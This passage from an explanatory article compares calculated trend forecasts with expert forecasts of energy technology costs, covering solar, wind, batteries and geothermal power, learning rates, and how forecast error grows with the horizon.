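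The calculated forecasts did better than the experts', according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the climate research centre where one of the four researchers works. Meng reports there that the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were also much more likely to include the actual cost. A range of that width should include it nine times out of ten, so the experts had been overconfident. They may still be, since their ranges for 2030 are generally narrower than the models'.

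Calculation reduced the error, but both methods still mostly overestimated costs. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than the cost in 2019. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, quotes researcher Elena Verdolini as saying that costs had fallen faster than "both historical data and expert opinions predicted".

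Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts for most technologies. They could compare only six of them, and some of the experts' ranges included the actual cost. The same climate policies can also make several of the six technologies cheaper at once, so the six comparisons are not independent tests.

The study compares trend models with expert judgement, but nobody showed the experts the trend and asked them to forecast again. The experts could have calculated the trend themselves, and some may have done so and decided that it would not last. The models may have done better because they compounded past progress correctly, or because nobody adjusted their results afterwards.

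Neglect of compounding also poorly explains the direction of the experts' errors. If something costs $100 and gets 10% cheaper every year, it costs $35 after ten years. Someone who ignores compounding and subtracts $10 every year expects it to be free by then. This mistake would have made the experts' cost forecasts too low, but they were too high. It could produce high forecasts only if the experts thought about how much a dollar buys, which grows by 11% a year in this example. Extending that growth in a straight line gives a cost of $47 after ten years. The experts more probably expected progress to slow or started from too low a rate.

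### Why both methods expected higher costs

Meng and colleagues think that widespread policies and social and market forces changed the energy sector, so that costs fell faster than past data suggested. Wind power is a clear example. Berkeley Lab, an American research laboratory, estimated in about 2020 that the learning rate for the cost of onshore wind power had averaged 35% to 46% over the previous five years, two to four times the long-term rate. If a forecaster had used a long-term rate of 15% just before the true rate rose to 40%, the forecast would be twice the actual cost after two doublings of production, even if the forecaster had calculated carefully.

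Experts revise their views after such surprises. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* describes a 2020 survey in which experts expected wind costs in 2050 to be about half of what experts had predicted in 2015. The laboratory attributes the change partly to cost reductions over those five years.

Solar power shows that calculating with a well-tested formula can still give a poor result. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that build integrated assessment models, large computer models of the economy, energy and climate.

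| | Fall in cost per year | Fall in cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 46% |
| Actual | 15% | 80% |

Models of this kind often include Wright's law, but modellers usually add restrictions, such as a minimum cost or a limit on how fast the world can install panels. They do this because cheaper panels lead to more installation, which makes panels cheaper still, so an unrestricted model would install them faster than is physically or socially plausible. Way and colleagues found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below these minimums. They also note that modellers call their results projections because they do not intend them as forecasts. Even so, a published forecast from 2010 that used Wright's law without these restrictions came much closer to the actual cost in 2020 than the projections did.

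Experts may also hesitate to state a result that they have calculated correctly. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, although solar costs had already fallen that much in that time. If he is right, some of the experts' error came from reluctance to accept their own results. However, his remark is an impression, and Meng and colleagues did not test it.

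Forecasts for batteries have missed by even more. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. A curve fitted to them reaches about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price battery packs had already reached in 2024. The individual forecasts vary widely, and packs for trucks may cost more than the average pack, but neither seems enough to explain a 26-year gap. *Clean technology cost projections*, published in October 2025, reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

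### How fast the error grows

A forecaster who extrapolates also needs to know how far off the result is likely to be. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives this from a simple model in which the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The forecaster averages the past changes and assumes the cost will keep changing at that rate.

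Such a forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year and add up, so their contribution to the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of years ahead, τ (tau). The estimated rate will also be slightly off, because the forecaster has only a limited number of past changes, m, to average. This mistake is repeated every year, so its contribution to the squared error grows with the square of τ. Measured in units of the variance of the yearly shocks, the expected squared error is roughly

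τ + τ²/m

With five past changes, this comes to 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year forecast. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this, so it is about 3.2 times as large at twenty years as at five, but only 2.4 times as large with 33 past changes. These are errors in the logarithm of the cost, so with 33 past changes, a forecast that is typically off by a factor of 1.6 at five years would typically be off by a factor of about three at twenty.

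The average of the past changes depends only on the first and last figures, because the ones in between cancel out. A forecaster who starts in an unusually expensive year will overestimate the rate of progress. Solar module prices fell by an average of about 13% a year between 1956 and 2013, but by about 10% a year from 1980. Over the next twenty years, the faster rate would lead to a price about half that reached at the slower rate.

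Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, plastics, beer and solar modules. For every possible starting year in the records, they forecast costs up to twenty years ahead using only the six most recent annual costs available at the time, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. A corrected formula fits well at nearly all horizons, although Farmer and Lafond chose the size of the correction to match these same errors.

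They applied the corrected formula to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, using 33 past changes. The same method gives these forecasts for five and twenty years ahead:

| | 2018 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle forecast | $0.50 | $0.11 |
| 95% range | $0.19 to $1.28 | $0.01 to $1.12 |
| Chance that the price is no lower than in 2013 | 14% | 4% |

The top of the five-year range is almost seven times the bottom, compared with about a hundred times for the twenty-year range, so the five-year forecast is much more informative for someone budgeting for solar modules. The twenty-year forecast is safer for predicting only whether modules will get cheaper, because a long decline outweighs a few bad years.

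Nagy and colleagues' forecast for home solar systems is also less certain for later years. Using data up to 2009, they calculated that electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they calculated 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range hardly changes, although the central forecast falls by two-thirds.

Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-improving technologies are less predictable. A typical yearly shock changed the cost of producing milk by about 2% and the cost of transistors by about a quarter, while the cost of DNA sequencing could easily double or halve relative to its trend. So the ranges for solar modules would probably be too narrow for something that changes as quickly as AI training compute.

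### Trends that stalled and costs that rose

Extrapolation can also make forecasts too optimistic. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, forecasts up to eleven years ahead showed no clear bias, but at longer horizons progress tended to be slower than predicted. The evidence at those horizons is weaker because there were fewer data. It still suggests the opposite error from the one in the energy forecasts for 2019, so a forecaster cannot assume that a calculated forecast will be too cautious.

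The tests probably also make extrapolation look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. They judged this from each technology's full record, including years the forecasts were meant to predict, so a forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies to leave out. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation, and only a select group has declined exponentially at a steady rate.

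Solar power belongs to that group, but its prices departed a long way from their trend in the early 2000s. Nagy and colleagues note that they rose for several years, partly because materials had become more expensive. Extrapolating the earlier decline would have produced forecasts that were too low for those years. But taking the rise as proof that the trend was over would have been a worse mistake, because costs then fell by 15% a year throughout the 2010s.

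The cost of coal-fired electricity did stop falling. Better power stations lowered it for part of the twentieth century, but fuel came to make up a growing share of it. Farmer and Lafond point out that, after adjusting for inflation, coal costs about as much as it did in 1890.

A simple example shows why such a limit is hard to see in advance. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $90 is for manufacturing and $10 for a raw material. Manufacturing gets 20% cheaper every year, and the price of the material never changes. The total falls by 18% in the first year, so a forecaster might extrapolate that rate:

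| | Extrapolated cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | $37 | $39 |
| After 20 years | $1.89 | $11.04 |

The five-year forecast is almost right, but the twenty-year forecast is less than a fifth of the actual cost. The forecaster could avoid this error by projecting manufacturing and materials separately. So cost floors can be reasonable, even though the climate modellers set theirs much too high.

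Switching between Moore's and Wright's laws would rarely have improved a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two laws' errors in forecasting the same costs. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Extrapolating past costs sometimes corrects overly optimistic expert forecasts. For several decades, American experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power by a factor of about three, according to research that Farmer and Lafond cite. The cost of nuclear electricity was generally rising over the period Farmer and Lafond studied, so a forecaster who extrapolated it would not have expected cheap nuclear power.

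Expert forecasts for geothermal power, which uses heat from underground, now differ from past cost trends in the same way. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, compiled a record of all 514 geothermal plants built over seventy years, 206 of them with known costs. Worldwide, costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of capacity, with an uncertainty range of 3% to 41%. But in 2024 the International Energy Agency used experts' estimates to project that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035.

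The result also depends on which plants a forecaster counts. In the United States, costs fell by 18% per doubling. After two doublings, the American rate implies that plants will be a third cheaper, while the global rate implies that they will be 44% more expensive. Electrolyser forecasts have a similar problem. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that even with the same learning rate, reasonable choices about how to apply Wright's law lead to substantially different projections. For example, if one type of electrolyser is still rare, its own production could double three times while the production of all types doubles once. At a learning rate of 20%, its projected cost would fall by 49% if the forecaster counts only that type, or by 20% if the forecaster counts all types.

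Mueller and colleagues interviewed 51 geothermal experts to find out why costs had risen. Developers had used the hottest and most accessible sites first, and every site has different rock, so drilling crews can apply little of what they learn on one project to the next. Solar panels, by contrast, are almost the same everywhere. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the models similarly gave lower costs than the experts for modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones.

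Hopes for cheaper geothermal power rest partly on new methods, such as fracturing the rock to let water through or circulating fluid in sealed wells. A trend from older plants may be of little use in predicting the cost of these methods, and experts can take into account developments that have not yet affected the data. Mueller and colleagues nevertheless think the new methods are unlikely to become cheaper worldwide as quickly as solar or wind power did, because the methods share many of the obstacles that made the older plants expensive.
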